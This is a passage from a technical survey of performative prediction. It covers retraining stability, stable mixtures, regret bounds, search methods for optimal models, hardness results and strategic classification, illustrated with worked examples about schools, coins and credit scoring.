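The value of ρ at which the problem becomes hard therefore depends on the required accuracy. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is hard for an error of a when ρ is at most 1 + a/0.0147, which is about 1.07 for an error of 0.001. The result holds even if the loss is squared error, the response is linear, and each parameter lies between 0 and 1. If the parameters had no limits, a learner that knew the response could look for the stable model by solving linear equations. Because of the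 limits, each parameter may be at 0, at 1 or in between, which gives about 3.5 billion combinations for 20 parameters.

A learner may not know the response and may only be able to deploy models and see the best fit to the data from each. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the number of deployments such a learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of parameters, again for ρ just above 1. This result doesn't depend on any conjecture about PPAD.

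At ρ = 1 the problem is still manageable, although plain retraining can fail. If the outcome is 1 − θ, retraining from 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and 0.8. Halpern iteration pulls each refit part of the way back to the starting model, by a smaller fraction each time. From the same start, it gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.5, 0.44, 0.5 and 0.457, and converges to the stable forecast of 0.5. It needs at most on the order of 1/error steps. Anagnostides and colleagues also point to an algorithm by Diakonikolas that still works when ρ exceeds 1 by an amount proportional to the error. The problem becomes hard at an excess also proportional to the error, so the gap between the easy and hard cases is small.

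These are worst-case results. In the credit-scoring simulation, retraining reached a stable model at a ρ of about 10,000. Anagnostides and colleagues proved hardness for strategic classification only in a version where the learner also sets the cost of manipulation. They leave the standard version open and suspect it may be easier.

### Choosing among models at random

The school in the cut-off example can escape the alternation by drawing a model at random for each pupil. A stable mixture is a random choice among models that no single model φ beats on the data the mixture brings about:

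E[DPR(θ, θ)] ≤ E[DPR(θ, φ)] for every φ,

where θ is the model drawn from the mixture. The mixture's gap is the most by which any single model beats it.

Suppose the school forecasts ½ − δ for half its pupils and ½ + δ for the other half. The lower forecast leads to outcome 1 and the higher one to outcome 0, so both miss by ½ + δ. The average loss is (½ + δ)², or ¼ + δ + δ². Half of the pooled outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best single forecast for them is ½, with a loss of ¼, which is δ + δ² lower than the school's loss.

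| Forecasts in the mixture | δ | Average loss | Lowest loss of a single forecast on the same data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.2601 | 0.25 | 0.0101 |

Plain retraining deploys 0 and 1 equally often, so mixing its models does not give a stable mixture. Mixing forecasts close to ½ can make the gap from stability arbitrarily small, but never zero, because that would require every forecast to be ½, and then the outcome would always be 0.

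Farina and Perdomo proved that a learner can find nearly stable mixtures without any assumption about how the population responds. Suppose the learner deploys θ₁, …, θ_T in turn and observes one data point zₜ from each D(θₜ). Its regret is

Regret_T = Σ ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − min over φ of Σ ℓ(zₜ; φ).

A no-regret algorithm keeps Regret_T/T close to zero for large T, even if an opponent chooses each data point after seeing the model. The theorem shows that if the algorithm is deterministic and the loss is bounded, the mixture that gives each of the T models equal probability has a gap of at most Regret_T/T, in expectation over the data.

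To prove it, take any model φ. The amount by which φ beats the mixture is

(1/T) Σ [DPR(θₜ, θₜ) − DPR(θₜ, φ)].

In round t, the learner can observe the difference ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; φ). The past data determine θₜ, and zₜ is then a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so the expected value of the observed difference is exactly the term for round t in the sum. Luck may make the difference too large or too small in a given round, but these errors average to zero. The expected amount by which φ beats the mixture is therefore the expected value of

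(1/T) Σ [ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; φ)],

and by the definition of regret this is at most Regret_T/T.

The proof uses the distribution map only to generate each zₜ, so the map may be discontinuous or respond arbitrarily strongly to the deployed model. The argument fixes φ before the data arrive. To cover a φ chosen afterwards, Farina and Perdomo add an error term that shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

Known bounds on regret then give the size of the gap. Let s be the steepest slope of the loss and w the width of the permitted range:

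| Method | Loss | Gap after T rounds, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Refitting to all past data | γ-strongly convex | s²(ln T + 1)/(2γT) |
| Gradient descent | Convex | 3sw/(2√T) |

The squared error of a linear model and the logistic loss are not strongly convex without a penalty. For these losses, another standard algorithm achieves a gap of order d·ln(T)/T, where d is the number of parameters.

Unlike plain retraining, refitting to all past data dampens the swings. In the cut-off example, each forecast is the average of all outcomes so far. Starting from ½, the forecasts are ½, 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and 3/7. They approach ½, so the mixture also becomes nearly optimal here. Its gap is at most (ln T + 1)/T after T rounds, or 0.056 after 100 rounds.

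The proof also works when several learners share a population. Narang and colleagues had required the square root of the sum of the learners' squared ρ values to be below 1, a condition that four navigation companies with ρ = 0.5 each violate. Farina and Perdomo require only that each learner use a no-regret algorithm. They also cover populations with memory, such as borrowers whose past defaults stay on record. For these populations, the guarantee applies to the sequence of deployed models, which on average does almost as well as the best fixed model would have done on the data the deployed models produced.

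### Fewer deployments

Using only one data point per deployment is wasteful. When s²/(2γ) = 1, the bound for refitting to all past data guarantees a gap of 0.001 only after about 10,000 deployments. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but replace its model only a few dozen times a year.

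Their method builds on a second proof that stable mixtures exist. In this proof, an opponent names a model φ and the learner then chooses a mixture. The learner can deploy φ itself, so φ does no better than the learner's choice. If the loss is convex, the minimax theorem allows the two to swap turns, so the learner can first choose a mixture that no φ outperforms by more than a tiny amount.

To find this mixture, the learner deploys a model and measures the slope of the loss on the resulting data. Any φ that fits those data better must lie on the downhill side, so the learner discards the rest of the range and deploys a model from the middle of what remains. After enough repetitions, no φ beats every deployed model by more than a small margin. The learner then calculates how often to use each deployed model, without deploying any more.

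In the cut-off example, this amounts to repeatedly halving the range of possible forecasts. A forecast of ½ leads to outcome 0, so the learner keeps the lower half of the range. A forecast of ¼ then leads to outcome 1, so it keeps the range from ¼ to ½. Its next two forecasts are ⅜ and 7/16, and its tenth is ½ − 1/1024. An equal mixture of the first and tenth forecasts has a gap of less than 0.0005, whereas ten rounds of refitting to all past data leave a gap of about 0.12.

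With d parameters, the method needs on the order of d·log(1/gap) deployments, ignoring smaller factors. For ten parameters and a gap of 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants, and about 70 more would make the gap a thousand times smaller. The total data needed grows roughly as d/gap², or as d/gap for a strongly convex loss.

No method can do much better when the gap must be below about 1/d. Farina and Perdomo proved this using populations whose data give only the value and slope of a hidden convex function at the deployed model. In these problems, the average model in a nearly stable mixture nearly minimizes the hidden function. Earlier work had shown that minimizing such a function takes on the order of d·log(1/gap) measurements, so finding the mixture takes at least that many deployments.

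### From a mixture back to one model

If ρ is at most 1, the learner can replace the mixture with a single model whose parameters are the mixture's average, θ̄. This requires a mixture that passes a stricter test, which Farina and Perdomo's method can ensure with large enough samples:

E[S(θ)·(θ − φ)] ≤ a for every φ,

where S(θ) is the average slope of the loss at θ on the data from θ. For a convex loss, any mixture that passes has a gap of at most a. Farina and Perdomo then proved that the gap of θ̄ is at most

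a + ((εβ − γ)/2)(E‖θ − θ\*‖² + E‖θ − θ̄‖²),

where θ\* is the best fit to the data from θ̄. Deploying θ̄ instead of the models in the mixture moves the data, which can raise the gap in proportion to εβ, but the curvature γ lowers it. When ρ is at most 1, the curvature is at least as strong, so θ̄ has a gap of at most a.

One of their examples shows why an ordinary stable mixture is not enough. A forecast of θ leads to an outcome of 2θ/3 and the loss is half the squared error, so ρ is ⅔ and the only stable forecast is 0. A mixture that forecasts 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise is also exactly stable, because the best single forecast for the pooled data, ½, has the same average loss of 1/24. But the mixture's average forecast, ¾, is not stable, because it leads to an outcome of ½.

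The number of deployments does not grow as ρ approaches 1, unlike in the bound for plain retraining. But a model with a small gap can still be far from the stable model when ρ is near 1.

### What a mixture gives up

A stable mixture is optimal only in hindsight. No single model would have had a lower loss on the data the mixture produced, but deploying a different model might have produced data on which that model's loss was much lower.

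Moving the school's cut-off from ½ to 0.9 illustrates the difference. A forecast just below 0.9 leads to outcome 1 and a loss of about 0.01, which is as low as the loss can get. But a nearly stable mixture has to match the average outcome, so it forecasts just below 0.9 for about nine pupils in ten and 0.9 for the rest. The pupils with a forecast of 0.9 get help and stay in school, at a loss of 0.81 each. The average loss is about 0.09, nine times the lowest possible. (In this case the lower loss is worse for pupils, because the school achieves it by helping nobody.)

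The models in a mixture may also fit their own data badly. With forecasts of 0.49 and 0.51 and the original cut-off, every pupil with the lower forecast drops out and every pupil with the higher one stays. Refitting either forecast to its own pupils would change it. The guarantee also assumes that people respond to the model the learner draws, not to the mixture as a whole. This is plausible for pupils who each receive their own prediction. But drivers affect one another, so a navigation company might have to draw a new model each day and use it for everybody.

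### Neural networks

The guarantees for mixtures require stronger assumptions about the loss than about the population. If the loss is not convex, even a nearly stable mixture may not exist. Farina and Perdomo give an example in which the outcome equals the deployed forecast, which lies between 0 and 1, and a forecast φ has loss 1 − (z − φ)² when the outcome is z. The deployed forecast always matches the outcome, so it has the highest possible loss, 1. For any mixture, a constant forecast of either 0 or 1 would have an average loss at least ¼ lower on the outcomes the mixture produces.

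The loss of a neural network is usually not convex in the network's parameters, but Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) observe in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* that it is usually convex in the network's predictions. Squared error, for instance, is a parabola in the prediction, however the network computes it. People also tend to respond to predictions, not parameters. Swapping two hidden units changes a network's parameters but none of its predictions, so it should not change the data.

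Mofakhami and colleagues therefore treat the data distribution as a function of the model's predictions f, and assume that

χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ ε‖f − f′‖².

Here ‖f − f′‖² is the average squared difference between the two models' predictions on the original population. The χ² divergence is the integral of (p′ − p)²/p, where p and p′ are the probability densities of the data under f and f′. Retraining converges to a single set of predictions if

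√(Cε)·M/γ < 1,

where γ is the loss's strong convexity in the prediction and M is its steepest slope. C is the most by which deployment can reduce how common any kind of person is. If C is 2, for example, no group can become less than half as common.

This assumption about the population is stronger in one respect, because the χ² divergence is infinite if one model leads to data that never occur under the other. That excludes the earlier credit simulation, in which every applicant in a fixed data set shifted to new feature values. Mofakhami and colleagues showed that the earth mover's distance cannot simply replace χ² here, because retraining could then alternate forever for any positive ε.

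The theorem also requires that the average of any two predictors in the allowed set be in the set too, which is generally false for networks of a fixed size. For squared error and a network that can approximate the ideal predictors to within κ, retraining ends near the stable predictor, at a distance proportional to κ, but the limit on how strongly the data can respond to the predictor is half as large. Each round of retraining must also find the exact best network, which gradient descent cannot guarantee.

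Mofakhami and colleagues tested this on credit data with a network of six hidden units. The network's output f lies between 0 and 1 − δ, and the lender rejects an applicant with probability f + δ. Rejected applicants replace the features they can manipulate with those of another applicant chosen at random. The theory guarantees that networks end up near the stable predictor when δ is above ⅔. They tried δ = 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, and retraining converged at 0.7 and 0.9 as predicted. But a large δ leaves the network little influence. At δ = 0.9, every applicant has at least a 90 percent chance of rejection, and the network can change that chance by at most 10 points.

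Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, drop the requirement of convexity altogether and aim for less. They look for a stationary point, a model whose fitting term is close to zero:

‖E[∇ℓ(z; θ)]‖² ≤ δ, with z from D(θ).

If the loss is strongly convex, the parameters are unconstrained, and δ = 0, this is the same as stability. For other losses, the model may be only a local minimum of the loss on the data it induces, or not a minimum at all. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that without convexity, a learner cannot expect to reach an exactly stable model.

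Li and Wai studied stochastic gradient descent under greedy deployment, where the learner releases every update. The expected squared fitting term at a randomly chosen update has a bound with two parts. The first shrinks as 1/√T. The second remains, and in the simplest case it is

4L_zε(σ + L_zε),

where L_z is how fast the loss changes with the data and σ measures the noise in the slopes from single data points. The remainder arises because each update lowers the loss on the current data, but releasing it moves the data and may raise the loss again. With L_z = σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the remainder is about 0.04. Lazy deployment, with many updates between releases, reduces it to about 0.0016.

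The result does not require ρ to be below 1, but it can be uninformative. In the linear example where retraining alternates between the two worst models, the fitting term is never larger than εβ. With a remainder of 4(εβ)², every permitted model would satisfy the result's criterion, even without noise.

In a simulation with 800 data points, the fitting term fell quickly and then levelled off, at a higher value when the response was stronger. Li and Wai also trained a network with 3,421 parameters on 4,601 emails, while simulated senders changed their emails to lower their spam scores. The network came close to a stationary point, and setting the strength of the senders' response to 0, 10 or 100 made little difference. Li and Wai suspect this is due to how they modelled the senders. When they raised the strength to 10,000, lazy deployment improved relative to greedy deployment, as the bounds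 suggest.

### Retraining on past data

Retraining can also converge for stronger responses if the learner reuses old data. In the earlier election example, where each point of forecast lead lowers the candidate's result by 1.5 points, plain retraining moves ever further from the stable forecast of 4. If the learner instead fits each forecast to the last two results, the results are 10, −5, 6.25, 9.06, −1.48, 4.32, 7.88, 0.86 and 3.45, and the swings around 4 die out. Pooling works here because the errors tend to have opposite signs and partly cancel. If each point of forecast lead raised the result by 1.5 points instead, the errors would all have the same sign, and the forecasts would still move away from the stable value.

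Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, studied this idea in a modified version of the framework of Mofakhami and colleagues. They removed C from the convergence condition, which leaves √ε·M/γ < 1, and proved that retraining on only the latest data can fail above that limit. Averaging the last two data distributions raises the limit to 2/√3, or about 1.155, under a slightly stronger assumption about the response. (The election example falls outside this theorem, which measures the response by χ².)

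They also ran the credit simulation with rejected applicants, averaging 500 runs per method, and measured how much a model's loss changed when its deployment moved the data. Using the last two data sets instead of one nearly halved this change, especially in the early rounds, and the advantage persisted after 50 rounds. Using more data sets helped further, but by less each time. Using the most recent half of the past data worked about as well as using all of it. The time and memory needed per round grow in proportion to the number of data sets used.

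There is a limit to how much past data can speed up retraining. Khorsandi and colleagues constructed a problem in the original framework of Perdomo and colleagues on which, however past data sets are weighted, retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at least ρ/2 per round in the long run, compared with ρ in the bound for plain retraining. At ρ = 0.9, cutting the distance a thousandfold on this problem would take about nine rounds even with the best weighting, ignoring constants, while plain retraining may need 66.

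## What it costs to find an optimal model

To find an optimal model, a learner has to know how people would respond to models it has not deployed, but each deployment shows the response to only one model. Izzo and colleagues therefore judge a method by the number of deployments it needs, since more data are easy to collect once a model is in use. Trying out models can also harm people. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, describe hospital models that estimate a patient's chance of dying. A high estimate can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the estimate look right. A hospital could hardly justify deploying distorted versions of such a model to learn their effects.

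If the learner assumed nothing about how people respond to a model, no number of deployments would be enough to find an optimal one. People might respond unusually to just one of infinitely many models, and the learner would almost certainly never try it. Farina and Perdomo observe that all known algorithms for finding optimal models make strong assumptions about the distribution map. Methods that assume more generally need fewer deployments.

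### Derivative-free search

Derivative-free search assumes nothing about the form of the response. The learner cannot calculate the slope of the performative risk, because the slope includes the steering term, but it can estimate the slope by deploying slightly altered models. In the simplest version, the learner picks a random direction u of length 1, deploys θ + δu for some small δ, and calculates

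g = (d/δ) PR(θ + δu) u,

where d is the number of parameters. Averaged over all directions, g is close to the slope at θ.

A single estimate can be far off, as in the biased coin example with μ = ε = 0.2. With only one parameter, u is either +1 or −1. Suppose the learner starts at the stable model, θ = 0.25, and uses δ = 0.1. If u = +1, it deploys 0.35, which has a risk of 0.1835, and g is 1.835. If u = −1, it deploys 0.15, which has a risk of 0.2035, and g is −2.035. The average is −0.10, which is the slope at 0.25, but both estimates are about 20 times too large in magnitude, and the first has the wrong sign. Even if the learner knew the risk of each deployed model exactly, it would need about 1,500 deployments to reduce the standard error to half the size of the slope. A smaller δ would increase this noise, while a larger δ would measure the slope over too wide a range.

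If the performative risk is convex, small steps based on these estimates still lead to an optimal model. According to Miller and colleagues, it takes about d²/Δ² samples to find a model with d parameters whose risk is within Δ of the lowest. For ten parameters and Δ = 0.01, that is a million samples, ignoring constants.

The learner can reduce the noise by subtracting a constant from every risk. In the coin example, subtracting 0.19 changes the two estimates to −0.065 and −0.135 and leaves their average at −0.10. *Zeroth-Order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Problems with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2024) adds a parameter to the estimate for the same purpose. Another option is to deploy both θ + δu and θ − δu and use the difference:

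g = (d/2δ) [PR(θ + δu) − PR(θ − δu)] u.

One such pair gives −0.10 for the coin. With many parameters, however, a pair measures the slope in only one direction.

Hikima and Takeda (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Gradient Estimators under Decision-Dependent Noise*, showed that averaging over several random directions before each step helps. They do not assume that the performative risk is convex, so their method guarantees only a model where the risk is nearly flat, which may be only a local minimum. With *d* parameters, reducing the slope to *a* takes on the order of *d*²/*a*⁶ samples, compared with *d*⁴/*a*⁶ for the best earlier method under similar assumptions. For ten parameters, that is about a hundredth as many samples. If the curvature of the risk also changes gradually, *d*²/*a*⁵ samples are enough. Varying one parameter at a time does worse, both in their theory and in their simulations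 of pricing and strategic classification. Reaching a slope of 0.1 with ten parameters still takes about 100 million samples, or 10 million if the curvature changes gradually.

These guarantees assume that the slope of the risk changes smoothly. *Stochastic Non-Smooth Non-Convex Optimization with Decision-Dependent Distributions* (2026) covers the case where the risk has kinks.

### Ruling out models without deploying them

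Derivative-free search uses only the loss of each deployed model. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, get more from each deployment by using all the data it produces. With data from D(θ), the learner can calculate DPR(θ, φ) for every other model φ. Deploying φ would move the data by at most ε‖θ − φ‖. Since the loss changes with the data at a rate of at most L_z,

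|PR(φ) − DPR(θ, φ)| ≤ L_zε‖θ − φ‖.

The learner therefore has upper and lower limits on the risk of models it has never deployed. Suppose that θ must lie between −½ and ½ in the coin example, so that L_z = 1, and that the learner knows ε is at most 0.2. It deploys θ = 0.25, with a risk of 0.1875. On the resulting tosses, any other model φ has a loss of 0.1875 + (φ − 0.25)². Its risk after deployment is therefore at least

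0.1875 + (φ − 0.25)² − 0.2|φ − 0.25|.

This is more than 0.1875 if φ is more than 0.2 away from 0.25. So a single deployment rules out every model below 0.05 or above 0.45, which is 60 percent of the range. A second deployment, at 0.35, also rules out the stable model and everything above 0.39. If the learner knew only the loss of the first deployed model, it could not rule out any other model.

The full algorithm works in phases. In each phase, it covers the remaining models with a grid and deploys the grid points in random order, skipping a point if earlier deployments have ruled out every model near it. Each new phase uses a finer grid and more precise estimates.

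This is a bandit method, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines and loses money on the bad ones along the way. The learner likewise bears the loss of every model it tries, so Jagadeesan and colleagues measure the total excess risk of all T deployed models:

Reg(T) = Σ [PR(θₜ) − PR(θ_PO)].

This performative regret differs from the regret used to find stable mixtures, because it compares each deployed model with what the optimal model would have achieved on its own data. A learner that stays at the stable model in the coin example adds about 0.004 to it every round, forever. For their algorithm, Jagadeesan and colleagues proved the bound

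Reg(T) = Õ(√T + T^((d+1)/(d+2)) (L_zε)^(d/(d+2))),

where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. Here d is a measure of how many models are nearly optimal, and it is at most the number of parameters. The √T comes from limited data. The other term comes from the population's response and vanishes if nobody responds.

This bound holds even when the performative risk is not convex, but the learner must know an upper limit on ε, and the search is slow when there are many parameters. The final model's excess risk shrinks as T^(−1/(d+2)), so for d = 10, halving it takes 4,096 times as many deployments.

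Jagadeesan and colleagues obtained a much better result for populations whose data shift linearly with the model. Regret then grows only as √T, where T is the number of deployments, so halving the average excess risk takes four times as many deployments. This rate holds for any number of parameters and still does not require the risk to be convex.

### Performative gradient descent

Izzo and colleagues make a stronger assumption in order to estimate the steering term directly. In their method, performative gradient descent, the learner knows what kind of distribution the data have but not how that distribution depends on the model. For example, it may know that the data are normally distributed with a fixed variance σ² and a mean f(θ) that changes with θ in some unknown way. For one parameter, the steering term is then

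E[ℓ(z; θ) (z − f(θ))/σ²] · f′(θ).

The learner can estimate everything here except f′(θ) from its current data. It estimates f′(θ) by dividing the change in the mean since an earlier deployment by the change in θ. If the model has d parameters, the learner fits f′(θ) to at least d such changes. It makes the first few deployments with ordinary repeated gradient descent.

The same idea works for the coin, with the chance of heads in place of the mean. Say the learner starts at θ = 0.2 with a step size of 0.5. The first step uses only the fitting term, which is −0.08, and leads to 0.24. At X = +1, the frequency of heads rises from 74 to 74.8 percent, so the learner estimates the response as 0.008/0.04 = 0.2. The steering term is then −2 × 0.2 × 0.24 = −0.096. The fitting term is now −0.016, so the two terms add up to −0.112 and the next model is 0.296. The models after that are 0.318 and 0.327,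 approaching the optimal value of 0.333. Without the steering term, the second step would have led to only 0.248.

Dividing by the step size magnifies errors more as the steps get smaller. If one of the two frequencies is off by a tenth of a percentage point, the estimated response changes by 0.025 after the first step, but by 0.11 after the step from 0.318 to 0.327. Larger steps reduce this error but miss any curvature in the response. For one parameter, normally distributed data and a convex performative risk, Izzo and colleagues found that progress stops after roughly δ^(−4/5) deployments if each estimate of f can be off by δ. For δ = 0.001, that is about 250 deployments, ignoring constants.

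In a simulation with five products whose average demand fell as prices rose, performative gradient descent found the best prices. Repeated gradient descent settled on prices that earned less, and exact retraining stayed at the highest permitted prices. Performative gradient descent also had a lower loss than repeated gradient descent in two other simulations, by about 9 percent for a spam filter and to less than a tenth for a linear regression. The simulated data had exactly the form that the method assumes, which real data may not.

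*How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) extends the method to populations that take time to adapt, but with a much weaker guarantee. According to Hikima and Takeda, the data requirement grows as d^25.5, compared with d^1.5 for the original method. The d^25.5 figure is an upper bound, and the method may need far less data in practice. In Izzo and colleagues' experiments, it clearly outperformed earlier methods.

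### Learning the response first

A learner that assumes a specific form for the response can learn the response first and then choose a model. In the coin example, two deployments were enough because the chance of heads was known to be linear in θ.

The learner needs fewer tosses to estimate ε if the two deployments are far apart. With θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.4, heads come up 74 and 78 percent of the time at X = +1, so ε = 0.04/0.2 = 0.2, and the optimal model is again 0.333. With 0.2 and 0.25, as before, the difference between the two frequencies is only a quarter as large, so the learner would need about 16 times as many tosses to estimate ε equally well. Small errors in ε add little to the risk. If the second frequency were 78.4 percent, the learner would estimate ε as 0.22 and deploy 0.35, whose risk is less than 0.0002 above the lowest possible.

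The two-stage method of Miller and colleagues applies this approach to populations whose data shift linearly with the model. The learner deploys varied models to estimate the shift, and also deploys θ = 0 to collect data without any shift. It then adds the estimated shift to these data to simulate the response to any model, and picks the model with the lowest simulated loss. For a suitable loss, and when the data have about as many dimensions as the model, reaching an excess risk of Δ with d parameters takes on the order of d/Δ data points. With ten parameters and an excess risk of 0.01, that is on the order of 1,000 data points, compared with a million for derivative-free search.

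On the credit-scoring simulator with a weak response (ε = 0.0001), the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. Both were clearly more accurate than methods that search for stable models. With a very strong response (ε = 100), the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, while derivative-free search failed to reach a useful accuracy despite extensive tuning. However, the simulated applicants shift their features linearly, which is the form of response the two-stage method assumed.

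### When the assumed response is wrong

When the assumed form is wrong, the limit that Lin and Zrnic proved still applies: the excess risk is at most twice the sum of the misspecification error and the statistical error, which comes from limited data. In their plug-in method, the learner fits a family of possible responses to data from varied models and deploys the model θ̂ with the lowest estimated risk, R̂. If the estimated risk is within E of the true risk for every model, then

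PR(θ̂) ≤ R̂(θ̂) + E ≤ R̂(θ_PO) + E ≤ PR(θ_PO) + 2E.

The middle step holds because θ̂ has the lowest estimated risk. The limit follows because E is at most the sum of the two errors.

The statistical error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of samples. Lin and Zrnic contrast this with the bandit method, whose excess risk they give as n^(−1/(d+1)), where d is the number of parameters. For 10,000 samples and ten parameters, these formulas give 0.01 and 0.43. A learner with a wrong but reasonable idea of the response can therefore do much better than one that assumes only a limit on the response's strength.

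But the guarantee is loose. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the learner describes 95 percent of the population correctly, while the other 5 percent behave unpredictably. Misspecification can then add as much as 0.2 to the excess risk, which is more than the optimal model's total risk in the coin example.

Lin and Zrnic ran simulations in which they fitted a linear response to data whose true response sometimes also had a quadratic part. The excess risk of the plug-in method fell quickly, approaching zero when there was no quadratic part and otherwise levelling off at a value that reflected how wrong the linear response was. Derivative-free search and performative gradient descent improved slowly, and a method for finding stable models soon stopped improving, at a higher excess risk. Lin and Zrnic found a similar pattern when simulated people manipulated their features at a cost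 that the learner had misjudged.

A learner can reduce the misspecification error by fitting a more flexible response. In the earlier curved-coin example, where the chance of heads is ½ + 0.2θ + 0.1θ², a straight-line fit led the learner to forecast 0.81 instead of the optimal 1. If the learner includes a quadratic term, it can determine both coefficients from deployments at θ = ½ and θ = 1, where heads come up 62.5 and 80 percent of the time. But the number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of parameters. With ten parameters, a full quadratic response has 55 more coefficients than a linear one for each quantity in the data. Lin and Zrnic suggest neural networks for learners that know little about the response and have plenty of data.

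Collecting more data before deployment cannot replace this kind of experiment. *PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* considers a learner that has only pre-deployment data and knows the response only to within certain intervals. For any algorithm, there are cases where its excess risk is on the order of the intervals' total width at least half the time.

### Comparing the cost of stability and optimality

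The table compares the main methods for ten parameters (d = 10), leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The permitted error is Δ = 0.01, which means the distance to the stable model for retraining, the gap from stability for mixtures, and the excess risk for optimal models. Two methods guarantee only a model where the performative risk is nearly flat, with a permitted slope of a = 0.1.

| Aim | Method | Main assumption | Requirement | Ten parameters |
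|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable model | Exact retraining | ρ below 1 | log(1/Δ)/log(1/ρ) deployments | 7, if ρ = 0.5 |
| Stable mixture | Method of Farina and Perdomo | Convex loss | d·log(1/Δ) deployments | 46 |
| Optimal model | Two-stage method | Data shift linearly with the model | d/Δ data points | 1,000 |
| Optimal model | Derivative-free search | Convex performative risk | d²/Δ² data points | 1 million |
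| Optimal model | Bandit method | Known limit on sensitivity | (L_zε)ᵈ/Δᵈ⁺² deployments | 10¹⁷, if L_zε = 0.2 |
| Nearly flat risk | Performative gradient descent | Known form of distribution | d^1.5/a⁴ data points | 300,000 |
| Nearly flat risk | Derivative-free search, several directions | Smooth performative risk | d²/a⁶ data points | 100 million |

The two-stage method's 1,000 data points can come from far fewer than 1,000 models. Determining a linear response to ten parameters takes eleven different models, if each one produces enough data. So if the response is linear, finding an optimal model may take no more deployments than finding a stable mixture. If the learner cannot rely on the response having any such form, finding an optimal model takes many more deployments, while finding a stable mixture takes the same number as before.

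Some learners can avoid most deployments. If each person responds only to their own prediction and their features stay fixed, a single randomized trial can replace many deployments, as in Kim and Perdomo's work on omnipredictors. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a learner with a good enough simulation of the response can train a nearly optimal model without any real deployments.

### Hard problems even when the response is known

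Once the learner knows the response, finding the model with the lowest risk takes only computation, but it may take an impractical amount. *Strategic Classification* showed that finding the optimal classifier is NP-hard, even when the learner knows exactly how everyone will respond. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give fast methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and design problems, for which decades of research have found none.

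Anagnostides and colleagues asked whether a local optimum is easier to find. In their version of the problem, the number of possible applicants is finite, and the classifier accepts or rejects each one separately. A classifier is a local optimum if no change to a single decision would make it more accurate after people have responded. They proved that finding such a classifier is PLS-hard.

PLS is a class of problems in which each candidate solution has a score and a set of neighbours, and the task is to find a candidate that scores at least as well as all its neighbours. A solution always exists, because a search that keeps moving to a better neighbour never revisits a candidate and must eventually stop. But with 100 possible applicants there are 2¹⁰⁰ classifiers, and the search may take an extremely large number of steps. A PLS-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in the class,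 and nobody has found a fast method for solving one.

The proof starts from a known hard problem of this kind: dividing the points of a network into two groups so that moving any single point would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. Anagnostides and colleagues build a population in which accepting or rejecting certain applicants corresponds to putting points in one group or the other, and the classifier's accuracy rises and falls with the weight of the links between the groups. A fast way to find a locally optimal classifier would therefore also solve the network problem quickly.

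These are worst-case results for classifiers that can treat every applicant differently. A learner that knows the response can find an optimal model efficiently if the performative risk is convex.

Choosing among models at random makes stable solutions easier to find, but not optimal ones. If people respond to whichever model the learner draws, a mixture's risk is the average of its models' performative risks, which cannot be lower than the risk of the best single model. Farina and Perdomo suggest looking for natural conditions under which stable and optimal models coincide. Learners could then find optimal models using the easier methods for finding stable ones.

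## How people respond to a deployed model

Theorems about stable and optimal models start from a distribution map, which researchers usually derive from an assumption about behaviour rather than from observation. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that recording the map from real deployments could be very expensive or unethical, and would cover only the models someone had tried. The most common alternative is strategic classification, which derives the map from each person's costs and benefits.

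### From one person's choice to the distribution map

Suppose a lender calculates a risk score θ·x from an applicant's features x and offers better terms for lower scores. The applicant can change x to x′, at a cost that grows with the square of the change, and chooses the x′ that maximizes

−θ·x′ − ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε).

The first term is the benefit of a low score and the second is the cost. The slope of the whole expression in x′ is −θ − (x′ − x)/ε, which is zero when

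x′ = x − εθ.

The expression curves downward everywhere, so this is its maximum. With a single feature, θ = 2 and ε = 0.5, the applicant lowers x by 1, which improves the score by 2 and costs 1, for a net gain of 1. Lowering x by 1.5 would improve the score by 3 but cost 2.25, for a net gain of 0.75.

The result is the shift that the credit-scoring simulation assumes. The constant ε, which is also the sensitivity of the distribution map, is large when features are easy to change. The response is smooth because applicants always gain slightly from a slightly lower score. For the same reason, everyone makes the same change, including applicants whose scores were already excellent.

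### Accept or reject

Many lenders only accept or reject applicants, so a slightly better score is worth nothing unless it reaches the cut-off. Suppose higher scores are now better, and a lender accepts everyone with a credit score of at least 620. A loan is worth $200 to each applicant, and raising a score costs $10 per point. Applicants below the cut-off will then pay for just enough points to reach 620, as long as they need no more than 20.

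| Applicant | Original score | Score when the cut-off is 620 | Score when the cut-off is 626 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 580 | 580 | 580 |
| B | 595 | 595 | 595 |
| C | 605 | 620 | 605 |
| D | 615 | 620 | 626 |
| E | 630 | 630 | 630 |

C and D raise their scores to exactly the first cut-off, and the others do nothing. As the lender raises the cut-off, C keeps matching it up to 625 and then gives up, so C's score drops by 20 points at once.

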